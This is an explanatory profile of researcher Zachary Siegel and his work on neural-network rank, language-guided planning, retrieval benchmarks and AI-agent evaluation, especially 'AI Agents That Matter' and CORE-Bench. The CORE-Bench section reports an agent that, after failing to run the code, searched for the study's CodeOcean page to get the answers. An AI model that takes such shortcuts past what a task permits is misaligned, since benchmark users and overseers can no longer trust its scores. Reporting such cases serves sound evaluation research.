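# Zachary S. Siegel: career and research on evaluating AI agents

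## Education, collaborators and current position

Zachary S. Siegel is a computer scientist and doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he works on robotics, cognitive science and AI in the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. As an undergraduate at Princeton University, he worked with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others on how to test AI agents. That research includes *CORE-Bench*, a test by Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues of whether agents can reproduce published science.

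Siegel's doctoral advisers are Leslie P. Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez, who both work on robot planning, and the cognitive scientist Joshua B. Tenenbaum, according to the Hertz Foundation's profile *Zachary S. Siegel*. The foundation, which funds doctoral study in the applied sciences, engineering and mathematics, named him one of its 19 new fellows in 2026. The fellowship covers tuition and a stipend for five years, according to MIT News (*MIT affiliates win 2026 Hertz Foundation Fellowships*, 2026). He also won a National Science Foundation fellowship that year, according to *Scarsdale Alum Zachary Siegel Awarded Hertz Fellowship*, an article on the local news site Scarsdale10583.

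Siegel left Scarsdale High School, in New York State, in 2021 and graduated from Princeton summa cum laude in 2025, with a B.S.E. in computer science and a minor in philosophy. Princeton University's *On Class Day, the department celebrates graduates* (2025) lists him among the 25 of 196 computer science seniors who received highest honors, and among the eight who won a prize for independent work. He also belongs to the honor societies Tau Beta Pi and Sigma Xi. He contributed to Princeton's research on agents as an undergraduate, including as first author.

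An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, prompts and a control loop. The agent takes actions, such as running commands or browsing the web, over many steps towards a goal. The same model may do much better in one scaffold than in another. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems.

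Computational reproducibility means getting a study's results again from its original code and data. It is less demanding than replication, which requires collecting new data. Construct validity is how well a test score measures the ability it is meant to measure. Suppose a benchmark task requires an agent to rerun a study's code and report one number from the output. If an old results file in the same folder contains that number, the agent can copy it without running anything. An agent that does this scores a point for an ability it hasn't used, so the benchmark has a construct validity problem.

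### The Princeton collaborators

Princeton University announced in July 2023 that Narayanan was taking over its Center for Information Technology Policy, a joint center of the engineering and public affairs schools. Two of Siegel's co-authors, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Stroebl, were Narayanan's doctoral students there. Kapoor studies the effects of AI on society, according to Princeton's *Five computer science graduate students named 2026 Siebel Scholars*. Stroebl came to Princeton from the Technical University of Munich and the Hertie School, and on a personal page lists rigorous evaluation of AI agents and bringing AI research closer to policy-making as main interests.

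Nitya Nadgir's position in 2024, when the group published its first joint papers, is unclear. *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), lists Nadgir as first author and as an independent researcher.

It is also unclear how Siegel came to join them. Neither the Hertz Foundation nor Princeton, in *Hertz Foundation awards fellowships for doctoral studies to four Princetonians* (2026), mentions the work on agents. The earliest dated evidence of the collaboration is "AI Agents That Matter", a critique of agent benchmarks that the five released in July 2024, the summer before Siegel's last undergraduate year.

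### Publications

ML Anthology lists six publications under the name *Siegel, Zachary S*, and two of them are versions of the same paper. The *Zachary S. Siegel* page on the bibliography site csauthors adds the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The list below combines these publications with the senior thesis and the 2026 paper, in order of first appearance.

- June 2022: *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, by Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), on what training does to the weights of a neural network. The authors revised and retitled it several times. Siegel is third of four authors under this title, and second of four in the versions for a NeurIPS workshop (2024) and the Conference on Parsimony and Learning (2025).
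- December 2023: *Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance*, by Wong, Mao and colleagues (2023), which appeared at the conference ICLR in 2024 as "Learning Grounded Action Abstractions from Language". Siegel is fourth of eight.
- July 2024: "AI Agents That Matter", in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, in 2025. Siegel is third of five.
- July 2024: *BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues (2024), a benchmark for search systems, at ICLR in 2025. Siegel is ninth of fifteen.
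- September 2024: CORE-Bench, also in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. Siegel is first of five.
- April 2025: *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains*, by Siegel (2025), the Princeton senior thesis, of which he is sole author.
- October 2025: "Holistic Agent Leaderboard", on shared infrastructure for evaluating agents. Siegel is a co-author.
- June 2026: the return to CORE-Bench by Nadgir and colleagues. Siegel is thirteenth of fourteen, and gives MIT as his affiliation.

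In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work and the senior researcher is listed last. By that convention, CORE-Bench and the thesis are the works most clearly Siegel's own. The affiliation on the 2026 paper indicates that the Princeton undergraduate and the MIT doctoral student are the same person, and that he continued to work on agent evaluation after changing fields.

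### Weight decay and the rank of neural networks

About half of the list was never about agents, so "changing fields" is perhaps too strong. The earliest item is mathematical. A neural network stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, so a matrix with thousands of columns but a rank of ten is much simpler than it looks. Earlier experimenters had found they could replace a trained network's matrices with low-rank approximations and lose little accuracy. Existing proofs of why training should produce nearly low-rank matrices covered only special cases, such as linear networks or data that a flat boundary can separate.

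Galanti and colleagues got a more general result by looking only at the training rule. In stochastic gradient descent, the computer draws a small batch of B examples at each step, computes the gradient G (how the error changes as the weights change), and moves the weights against it by an amount that the learning rate μ sets. Weight decay adds a penalty of strength λ on large weights, which shrinks all of them slightly at every step. One step of training is then

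W(T) = (1 − 2μλ)·W(T−1) − μ·G(T−1).

The same formula holds for W(T−1), and for the step before it. Substituting backwards n times gives

W(T) = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ·W(T−n) − μ·[G(T−1) + (1 − 2μλ)·G(T−2) + … + (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ⁻¹·G(T−n)].

The first term is what remains of the weights from n steps ago, and it decays exponentially. The rest is a sum of n batch gradients, each of which averages the gradients of B examples. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one example is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so it has rank at most one, and the whole sum has rank at most nB. (In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to m patches of an image, the limit is mnB.) With weight decay, the weights are therefore always close to a matrix that consists only of recent updates, and the number of those updates limits its rank.

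Choosing n large enough to make the leftover term smaller than a tolerance ε yields the theorem. After enough training, the normalized weight matrix lies within ε of some matrix whose rank is at most

m·B·log(2/ε) / (2μλ).

The proof assumes that the overall size of the weights settles as training goes on, which the authors checked in their own runs. It assumes nothing about the data, and the formula does not depend on the network's width or depth. It follows that smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay should all lower the rank. Without weight decay (λ = 0), the bound is infinite, so there should be no such pull toward lower rank.

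To test this, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 image collection for 500 epochs per run, changing one setting at a time. They estimated rank by counting the singular values of each normalized matrix above a small threshold. Ranks changed as predicted, and batch size made little difference without weight decay. Other architectures, including a small vision transformer, behaved the same way.

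The bound is loose. For a network 10,000 units wide, with B = 6, μ = 0.1 and λ = 0.008, the formula allows a rank of about 7,100 at the generous tolerance of ε = 0.3. That is below the width, so the theorem rules something out, but not much. The link to generalization (how well a network does on examples it has not seen) is weaker still. In the paper's experiments, networks trained with smaller batches had lower rank and better test accuracy, but batch size also changes other things about training, so the comparison does not isolate rank as the cause. The paper calls the effect on generalization marginal.

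### Learning actions from language

The paper with Wong and colleagues is closer to what Siegel does now. It concerns planning over long horizons, where a robot or game character must make dozens of small movements in sequence to reach a goal. Planners handle this by working in larger units, such as "heat the egg", and filling in the movements afterwards. Engineers normally write these units by hand for each new setting. Wong and colleagues built a system, Ada, that uses a language model to propose the units and then tests which ones work.

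When told to bring a hot egg to the table, the language model first writes a rough sequence of actions, and it may invent names for actions the system does not have yet, such as "heat-object". In response to a second prompt, the model formally defines each new action by the conditions that must hold before it and the effects that hold after it. A conventional planning program then searches for a sequence of the defined actions that reaches the goal, and a lower-level search looks for the movements that carry out each one. Ada counts how often each action appears in a plan and how often it succeeds when executed, and keeps only the actions that clear a threshold on both counts. Ada discarded a proposal to clean objects with a towel, which is a reasonable idea, but in the simulated household an object becomes clean only when it is washed in a sink.

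The researchers tested Ada with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model of the time, on a simplified version of Minecraft and on ALFRED, a set of simulated household chores. They compared it with three other methods that used the same model. The first used the model only to translate the goal, the second to write the sequence of subgoals, and the third to write a library of small programs and call them in order.

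| Method | Minecraft, combined mining and crafting | ALFRED |
|---|---|---|
| Language model translates the goal only | 9% | 21% |
| Language model writes the subgoals | 6% | 2% |
| Language model writes and calls programs | 10% | 2% |
| Ada | 100% | 79% |

Ada's 100% on the combined Minecraft tasks measures how well it recombined old skills, since it used only actions it had learned on simpler tasks. In the experiments, the language model was good at suggesting relevant steps but poor at putting them in a workable order. For instance, it lost track of whether the robot's one gripper was full. Ada does not rely on the language model to order the steps.

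The results are narrower in scope than they appear from the numbers alone. The researchers supplied the vocabulary for describing the world (whether an object is hot, what is on the table) and a ready-made command for moving to a location, and they left out fine motor control. On ALFRED, they counted a task as solved if any of four guesses at the goal led to success. Some of the remaining failures came from imprecise human instructions, such as asking for a cabbage when the person wanted lettuce, and some came from geometry, such as fitting a tall bottle onto a shelf.

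### A harder test for search

BRIGHT is a benchmark for search systems, not agents. Su and colleagues built it because they observed that in most retrieval tests, the right document shares words or an obvious topic with the query, so a system can score well by matching those alone. A programmer with an error message, or an economist looking for another story that illustrates the same theory, needs documents that share little wording with the question.

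They collected 1,384 queries in 12 datasets. Just over half came from StackExchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, in fields such as biology, economics and robotics. For these queries, a web page counted as relevant only if an accepted or well-rated answer linked to it, and if a student annotator and two doctoral students in the field all agreed that it helped with the question. Annotators also searched Google for unhelpful pages on the same subject, so that relevant pages could not be identified by topic alone. The other queries were coding and mathematics problems, for which the relevant document was a page of documentation, a theorem, or a solved problem that used the same algorithm or theorem.

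The best of the 13 retrieval models tested in 2024 had scored 59.0 on a standard collection of retrieval tests, but it scored 18.3 on BRIGHT. The measure, nDCG@10, rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results, and a perfect score is 100. Scores rose by up to 12.2 points when a language model first wrote out its reasoning about the query and the system searched with that text. Further training on BRIGHT's own documents brought no substantial gain, which is some evidence that a model does not score well merely because those pages were in its training data.

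Researchers have kept using BRIGHT. *QReason* (2026) uses it to test a method for reordering search results. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) introduces BRIGHT-PRO, an extended version built only from the StackExchange part, on the grounds that the coding and theorem queries depend too much on specialized syntax and formal logic to measure general reasoning.

### Inferring other people's goals

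Siegel's senior thesis asked how a person works out the goal behind a few observed actions, which is the reverse of Ada's task of finding actions that achieve a given goal. Tom Griffiths at Princeton and Jacob Andreas at MIT advised the thesis. Andreas and Tenenbaum had both co-authored the Ada paper, so Siegel was working with his future laboratory well before he moved there.

The thesis uses Bayesian inference, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

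P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

An observer weighs each possible goal by how common it is and how well it would explain what the other person has done so far. If someone takes out flour and eggs, pancakes may be a better first guess than fresh pasta because more people make them, but a rolling pin would make pasta more likely. This is harder outside the laboratory, where the list of possible goals has no obvious end. Siegel's model compares the partial observations with a learned library of possible plans, each with its own prior likelihood.

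Siegel built a cooking domain called Recipe-Graph, asked people to predict goals in it, and compared their predictions with the models'. The two correlated, and he concluded that Bayesian inference can capture how people make such predictions. The correlation supports that conclusion, but it does not establish that people do anything like this calculation in their heads, since a simpler rule of thumb might produce similar guesses.

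### Stated aims

Siegel's plans at MIT combine these lines of work. According to the Hertz Foundation, he wants to combine robot planning with Bayesian inference to build machines that learn from little data and cope with new situations. He is particularly interested in combinatorial generalization, the human ability to solve an unfamiliar problem by using known skills in new combinations, without a new demonstration. Ada did this on a small scale in Minecraft.

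Siegel told Scarsdale10583 in 2026 that he wants to understand and model human intelligence, both to build generally intelligent robots and to explain our own minds. He said that most recent progress in AI had gone into stronger and more commercially viable models, while how people learn "in such remarkably general ways" had received little attention. He hopes the doctorate will bring him "a step closer towards building Lt. Commander Data", the android in *Star Trek*. He seems to object to where the field puts its effort rather than to language models themselves, since Ada relied on a commercial one for its knowledge of kitchens and tools.

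That is the only such statement that is easy to find, and he did not discuss AI risk, timelines or policy in it. If he has given a talk or an interview on those subjects, it is not prominent. In the papers on agents, Siegel and at least four co-authors do take positions on how developers should test their systems and what buyers can conclude from a score.

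## The 2024 critique of agent benchmarks

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues argued in *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) that benchmark scores are a poor guide to which agents are useful. Leaderboards ranked agents by accuracy alone, regardless of cost, and many benchmarks allowed developers to fit an agent to the tasks. The researchers often could not reproduce published scores when they reran the agents.

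It is unclear which parts of the work are Siegel's. The preprint marks Kapoor and Stroebl as equal contributors. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) published the journal version in May under the same title, without stating who did what. Kapoor, Stroebl and Narayanan (2024) had reported the main cost experiment on April 30 in a blog post, *AI leaderboards are no longer useful*, before Siegel's name appeared on the work. He may therefore have contributed to the later parts, but that is a guess.

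### Paying for accuracy

Language models are partly random, so a model that fails a problem may solve it on another attempt. Suppose it succeeds with probability p each time, and there is a reliable way to recognize a correct answer. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1−p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1−p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 30% of the time would solve it 83% of the time if allowed up to five attempts. The model would be no better, and its user would pay for an average of 2.8 attempts instead of one.

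Independence matters a great deal here. Imagine a model that always solves 30% of the problems in a test and never solves the others. Its average on a single attempt is also 30%, but retrying gains it nothing. Real models fall somewhere between these cases. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, went from close to 0% to over 15% with 1,000 attempts per problem, and to over 30% with a million. If all the problems had been equally hard and the attempts independent, a rate that gives 15% after 1,000 attempts would have given practically 100% after a million. (Only ten answers per problem counted, so AlphaCode also lost some successes in choosing among its attempts.)

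The authors tested how much of the progress on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, came from repetition of this kind. The problems come with example tests that an agent can run before it submits an answer, and a further set of tests decides the score. They reran three published agents. LDB debugs its failed programs, LATS searches through alternative solutions, and Reflexion prompts the model to write down why its last attempt failed. Against these they set three baselines that need hardly any design:

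- Retry calls the same model up to five times, until the program passes the example tests.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0 to 0.5 along the way.
- Escalation starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table shows means over five runs with the April 2024 version of GPT-4. The models are obsolete, so only the comparison between rows is still useful.

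| System | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 as debugger | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation, ending with GPT-4 | 85.0% | $0.27 |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and was no more accurate. The best version of LDB was as accurate as warming but cost more than twice as much. The paper's claim that LDB costs over 50% more than warming does not hold for every version. The version with the cheaper debugger cost slightly less than warming and scored two points lower.

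Escalation did worse than a single call to GPT-4, a case where the retry formula fails. Some programs from the cheap models passed the example tests but failed the final ones, so the agent stopped too early. In the conference talk *Building and evaluating AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor (2025) later listed imperfect checking among the things an evaluation has to account for.

The authors plot accuracy against cost and identify the Pareto frontier, which consists of the agents for which no alternative is both more accurate and cheaper. LATS is far from it. They also allow mixtures, because a developer can randomly divide problems between two agents. Sending 56% of the HumanEval problems to warming and 44% to escalation would give an expected accuracy of 89.6%, the same as one GPT-4 call, for about $1.49 instead of $1.93. A single GPT-4 call is therefore off the frontier, even though no single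 agent in the table is both more accurate and cheaper.

The argument applies even to researchers who don't care about money. Retrying raises accuracy without any new idea, so a researcher who sees only accuracy cannot tell whether a clever design has achieved anything. In the preprint, the authors wrote that evidence was lacking that planning, reflection and debugging were behind the reported gains. In the journal version, they softened this to say that it was unclear whether they were, and added evidence for the opposite view. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, beat the older GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even when the testers accounted for computing power.

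*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) provides broader evidence on simple baselines. It audited nine studies of systems in which several models exchange messages, which their developers often compare with a single answer from one model. The group beat the single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against a baseline that drew several answers from one model and, for instance, took a majority vote. In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote over five answers 74.7%. The vote also used less computation than the debate, because it counted the answers the agents gave before the debate began.

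Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also made the rule for such comparisons more exact. A researcher can credit a gain to coordination only if the system beats a baseline that uses at least as many resources, but a baseline that uses no more resources than the system is enough to rule a gain out.

*PACE* mostly concerns debate rather than coding agents, so it supports the general argument more than the HumanEval result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, includes the rule that developers should compare elaborate systems with direct calls and retries, but lists one re-evaluation study and no strong evidence in support. That rating is fair, since the 2024 experiment covered one benchmark of short problems. Siegel and his coauthors acknowledged that planning or debugging might help on harder programming tasks.

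Reporting cost has become more common, though the idea predates 2024. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, had already criticized leaderboards for neglecting qualities such as compactness and energy efficiency. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) explicitly follows Kapoor and colleagues in recording cost alongside success. In *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of 75 healthcare tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 38 tasks for $136 and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 for $354. Both are on the frontier of cost and accuracy, but Opus's five additional successes cost about $44 each, against less than $4 per success for Sonnet, a tradeoff that a ranking by accuracy would not show.

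### Spending on design to save in use

Once developers measure cost, they can design agents to reduce it. An agent has a fixed cost F, which its developer pays once to find good prompts and settings, and a variable cost v for each task it performs. The total cost after n tasks is F + v·n, so spending more on F can lower the total over enough tasks if it reduces v.

Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They started from DSPy, a framework that improves an agent's prompts automatically, mainly by adding worked examples. More examples can raise accuracy, but the user pays for the added text with every question. The researchers therefore searched for settings that kept accuracy high and the examples short. They varied the choice and number of examples, the temperature, and whether to add formatting instructions,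 then compared the result with DSPy's two standard methods. They measured accuracy as the share of 200 test questions for which the agent found all the right documents.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Fixed cost | Variable cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, DSPy few-shot | 47.0% | $0.03 | $0.384 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $2.70 | $0.376 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimization | 50.9% | $2.71 | $0.174 |
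| Llama-3-70B, DSPy few-shot | 62.2% | $0.03 | $0.661 |
| Llama-3-70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $4.82 | $0.643 |
| Llama-3-70B, joint optimization | 60.1% | $3.84 | $0.374 |

Variable cost fell by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. The new design breaks even with an old one after

n = (F_new − F_old) / (v_old − v_new)

tasks. Against the few-shot method, that is 1,275 questions for GPT-3.5 and 1,332 for Llama, which the authors round up to 1,350. Against random search, which has its own fixed cost, the saving begins almost at once.

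This is a demonstration on one task, and the authors present it as a starting point. The error bars cover repeated runs of the finished agents, but not the luck in the search for a design. With Llama, accuracy was one or two points lower than with the standard methods. That difference is within the noise of a test this small, but it might matter to a user.

Later developers have tried to cut costs through the choice of model as well as the prompt. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a method for assigning each task to a smaller or larger agent. The method improved the frontier in every group of search tasks and all but one group of coding tasks.

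### Research scores and purchasing decisions

A researcher testing whether a new architecture works needs a measurement that stays the same from year to year. Dollar prices change, so Kapoor and colleagues accept training compute or the number of parameters as a substitute. A company choosing a product needs to know the actual price, which parameter counts can misrepresent. For example, Mistral, a French AI developer, advertised its Mixtral models with a chart of accuracy against active parameters, which are the parameters a model uses to process any one piece of text. Mixtral 8x7B looked about as costly as Llama 2 13B on that chart, but in June 2024 it cost twice as much on Anyscale, a company that sells access to both.

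The NovelQA benchmark is an example of a good research test that can mislead a buyer. It measures how well models answer questions about whole novels, and it asks all the questions about a novel at once, after the model has read it a single time. "AI Agents That Matter" compared this method with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which finds a few relevant passages and gives the model only those. Both methods were about 68% accurate. Over the benchmark's 88 novels, RAG cost $52.80 and reading the full text cost $99.80, so RAG seemed to save about half.

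Readers, however, usually ask one question at a time. For a single question about a new novel, RAG cost about 5 cents and reading the whole book about $1.12, or 22 times as much. The gap would narrow if a provider stored the processed novel between questions, and the authors ran the accuracy test only once because of its cost. Even so, a price measured under one pattern of use may be badly wrong for another.

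Providers charge different amounts for the same model and may change their prices overnight. Kapoor and colleagues therefore say evaluators should publish the number of input and output tokens (the pieces of text for which providers charge) along with the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. They built a small web page that does this. When two agents use the same model, as LATS and warming do, a price change hardly affects the ratio of their costs.

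Token counts are useful for recalculating a price, but they are a poor replacement for it. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one, because its tokens were expensive. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that evaluators should report separately, including elapsed time and calls to outside tools.

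### Shortcuts and holdout sets

Agent benchmarks often contain only a few hundred tasks, and a developer can write knowledge of those tasks directly into an agent's scaffold. In principle, a lookup table of answers would score 100% on many of these benchmarks. The usual protection is a holdout set, test material kept from developers so they cannot fit a system to it.

The authors add that the holdout has to match what the benchmark is meant to measure. New examples of the same kind are enough to test a narrow skill, but they cannot show whether an agent can handle an unfamiliar task. The authors distinguish four levels of generality and count a benchmark as adequate if its developers had a suitable holdout or had indicated they would make one.

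| Level | What the agent should handle | What to hold out | Adequate, 2024 survey | Adequate, 2025 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One task, with familiar kinds of data | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | One task, under changing conditions | Examples of a different kind | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Any task in a domain, such as web browsing | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
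| General-purpose | Tasks in several domains | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

That is 5 of 17 benchmarks in the preprint and 8 of 33 in the journal version. Of those 33, 17 had no holdout and no stated plan for one. The counts are approximate because Siegel and his coauthors often had to guess which level a benchmark's developers intended. They also applied the standard to their own CORE-Bench, which the journal version lists as a task-specific benchmark that holds out only papers from the same disciplines, when it should hold out papers from other disciplines.

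Without a suitable holdout, developers can tailor an agent to a benchmark's tasks, as happened with WebArena. It has 812 tasks on copies of six websites, including Reddit and GitLab. An agent called STeP led its leaderboard with a score of 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next agent. STeP's developers had written policies for the kinds of task in the test. For example, to open a user's profile on the Reddit copy, STeP added "/user/" and the name to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses.

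Small weaknesses of this kind add up because a task may use dozens of policies. If each of 30 steps works 98% of the time and failures are independent, the whole sequence works only 55% of the time. Retrying improves the odds because only one attempt has to succeed, but here every step does, so longer sequences fail more often.

STeP's developers aimed to build reusable policies for tasks known in advance, so Kapoor and colleagues do not accuse them of cheating. But a buyer who saw the leaderboard might expect 35.8% accuracy on other websites, where Kapoor and colleagues predict that STeP would be drastically less accurate. Their prediction is plausible, but they did not test it. They hold benchmark developers responsible for closing such shortcuts, arguing that fixing one benchmark is easier than inspecting every agent.

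Benchmarks can also make agents look less useful than they are. Most allow no human help, while in practice a person may correct an agent halfway through. The authors cite an experiment in which simple feedback raised GPT-4's score from 0% to over 86% on a group of hard programming problems.

### Why published results did not reproduce

The authors trace the failures they found to five causes:

1. Evaluation scripts assume a particular design of agent. Developers whose agents work differently have to write their own scripts, and the results may no longer be comparable.
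2. Researchers reuse tests built for plain language models. Three HumanEval problems have no example tests, which the coding agents need. The developers of Reflexion and LATS dropped those problems, and LDB's developers wrote new tests for them, yet the scores appeared side by side.
3. Evaluation is expensive, so few researchers repeat it or report error bars. At a limit of $4 per task, one run of an agent on the more than 2,000 tasks of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, could cost over $8,000.
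4. The environment can interfere. WebArena's copy of Reddit limits how often a user may post, so tasks run in quick succession are more likely to fail. The limit affected 30 of STeP's 129 Reddit tasks.
5. Evaluation code contains bugs. In one of STeP's logs, the agent correctly reported that the site had blocked its post, and the script still recorded a success.

These errors were large enough to change conclusions. LATS's published score on HumanEval was 94.4%, but Siegel and his coauthors measured 88.0%. About three points of the difference came from a script that ran only some of the final tests. The LDB paper reported 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, but they measured 89.6%, so GPT-4 achieved most of LDB's apparent improvement without it. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 86.5%, so the use of a newer version does not explain the gap.

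The call for a standard evaluation framework led to the group's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The expense of running evaluations has been harder to remove. One option is to run only part of a benchmark. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, tested this by replaying public results to check whether a random subset of tasks would have produced the same winner between two agents. Huang required few wrong conclusions, coverage of every group of tasks, and no more than a quarter of comparisons left undecided. For AppWorld, which tests agents on operating everyday apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%, and for the related SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough.

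## CORE-Bench: testing whether agents can reproduce research

Two months after "AI Agents That Matter", the same five researchers released the benchmark CORE-Bench, with Siegel as first and corresponding author. It concerns computational reproducibility. Attempts to reproduce a study often fail even when its authors have shared their code and data, which should make the task routine. Siegel and colleagues reviewed the results of a 2022 challenge in which independent researchers tried to reproduce machine learning papers. The participants fully reproduced only 18 of the 28 papers that came with code and data. In six cases they failed even after talking to the paper's authors. In earlier surveys of other fields, failures ranged from 3 of 17 studies in medicine to 39 of 41 in the geosciences.

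Failures to reproduce results mostly have mundane causes. Authors don't record which version of a library they used, or they worked on a different operating system, or their results vary from run to run. An agent that could deal with such problems would help authors check their work before publication and journals check submissions. The researchers also saw reproduction as a first step towards agents that do new research, which often has to begin by rerunning older work for comparison.

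### From 5,090 capsules to 90 papers

Building a test like this requires knowing the right answers, and checking a single paper from scratch can take hours. Siegel and his coauthors therefore used CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish "capsules" containing a study's code, its data and the computing environment it needs. A capsule usually runs easily, but reproducing the results becomes hard when the environment is removed, so the team could create difficult tasks with little work.

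They started with all 5,090 capsules on the site and applied ten criteria. Each capsule had to belong to a public paper in computer science, medicine or social science, with code in Python or R and a README file. It had to be under 10 GB and run on the researchers' own machines. The code had to finish within 45 minutes, start from a fairly simple command, label its outputs and give nearly the same results each time. One rejected capsule gave a "spike probability" of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second.

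These rules make the benchmark less realistic because they exclude slow, disorganized or erratic code, which is presumably the code people most need help with. The researchers accepted this because they wanted a high score to be attainable.

Ninety papers remained, with 37 in computer science, 28 in social science and 25 in medicine. Half are training papers, which developers may study, and half are test papers. For each paper, the researchers wrote one to eight questions about the output, such as a model's test accuracy or a correlation shown in a plot. They then turned each paper into tasks at three levels of difficulty.

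| Level | What the agent gets | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Easy | The output of a successful run | Find the answers |
| CORE-Bench Medium | A Dockerfile (a recipe for rebuilding the environment) and instructions | Run the given command, then find the answers |
| CORE-Bench Hard | The README, code and data, but no Dockerfile | Install the libraries, work out and run the command, then find the answers |

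The 270 tasks come from 90 papers, each used at three difficulty levels. The test score at each level covers 45 papers, so each paper accounts for 2.2 percentage points.

### From the README to an answer

On the Hard level, the agent starts with a folder of files and a prompt that describes the analysis to run and the results to report. It has to read the README, install the code's dependencies, run the code, look through the output, and write each answer next to its question in report.json.

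Siegel and colleagues present one run in which CORE-Agent, a scaffold they built for the benchmark, never got the code to produce its output. The agent used GPT-4o, and the capsule contained a simulation of how things spread through a network. The agent read the README, identified a script called epidemic.py, and looked for a file listing the required Python libraries, but there was none. It installed a library that the script obviously needed and ran the script, which stopped because another library, network-diffusion, was missing. The agent found that library on the web and installed the current version, 0.14.4, but the script stopped again because it relied on a component that only version 0.6 supported.

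The agent worked out that it might need an older version but did not find the right one before its budget ran out. A person could easily get stuck at the same point, since the capsule had no documentation of the version. After about sixty steps, the agent began searching for the capsule's page on CodeOcean. It failed only because the page required JavaScript, which its browsing tool could not run. The researchers blocked CodeOcean in the benchmark software they released and warned that developers would need better restrictions on what agents can do online.

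In another run, on the Easy level, the agent had to identify which of two places had the lower homicide rate in 2000 and report a p-value from a plot of trust in the police. The results folder held more than thirty files. The agent opened Figures 2 and 3, but the p-value was in Figure A17. In report.json, it submitted "Colombia" for the first answer and, for the second, "> 0.05", which it had inferred from error bars in the wrong figure.

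That task counted as a failure regardless of the first answer, because an agent has to get every question right. Each task also includes at least one question whose answer, usually a number, is impractical to guess.

### Scoring and running the test

To establish the right answers, the researchers ran each capsule three times themselves. For 164 of the 181 questions the answer does not vary. For the other 17, they accept any number within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should fall 95% of the time. With n runs whose standard deviation is s, the usual formula is

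mean ± t · s · √(1 + 1/n),

where t depends on the number of runs and is 4.30 for three.

Suppose three runs give a model's accuracy as 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The mean is 0.81 and s is 0.01, so the interval is 0.81 ± 4.30 × 0.01 × 1.155, or about 0.76 to 0.86. An answer of 0.84 would pass, although it is higher than all three results. The interval is this wide because three runs give only a rough estimate of how much the results vary. An agent that ran the code with slightly wrong settings might therefore be marked correct, but only on a few questions.

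The scoring was otherwise pedantic. An agent that copied a question into report.json without its final period got no credit for a correct answer. A UK government reimplementation of CORE-Bench ignores such punctuation.

Agents had up to two hours per task, so running all 270 tasks in sequence could take over 20 days. The researchers wrote a program, or harness, that rents a separate virtual machine for each task. A manager computer copies the agent and the capsule to each machine, starts all the machines at once, collects and scores the answers, and deletes the machines. The benchmark then takes a little over two hours. Using separate machines also means that every task starts from the same clean state and that the agent is kept away from the code that grades it. This prevents some of the faults the group had found in other benchmarks, such as tasks that interfere with one another.

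### Results in 2024

The researchers compared two scaffolds. The first was AutoGPT, a popular general-purpose agent, with an added tool for reading images. The second was CORE-Agent, a version of AutoGPT that they adapted over a few days. They read logs of the agent's failures on the training papers and wrote hints to prevent them. For example, they told it to install all the libraries before running anything, and to list the output files and inspect the five most relevant. They also added an automatic check that report.json existed and had the right entries.

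| Agent and model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, GPT-4o | 60.00% | 57.78% | 21.48% |
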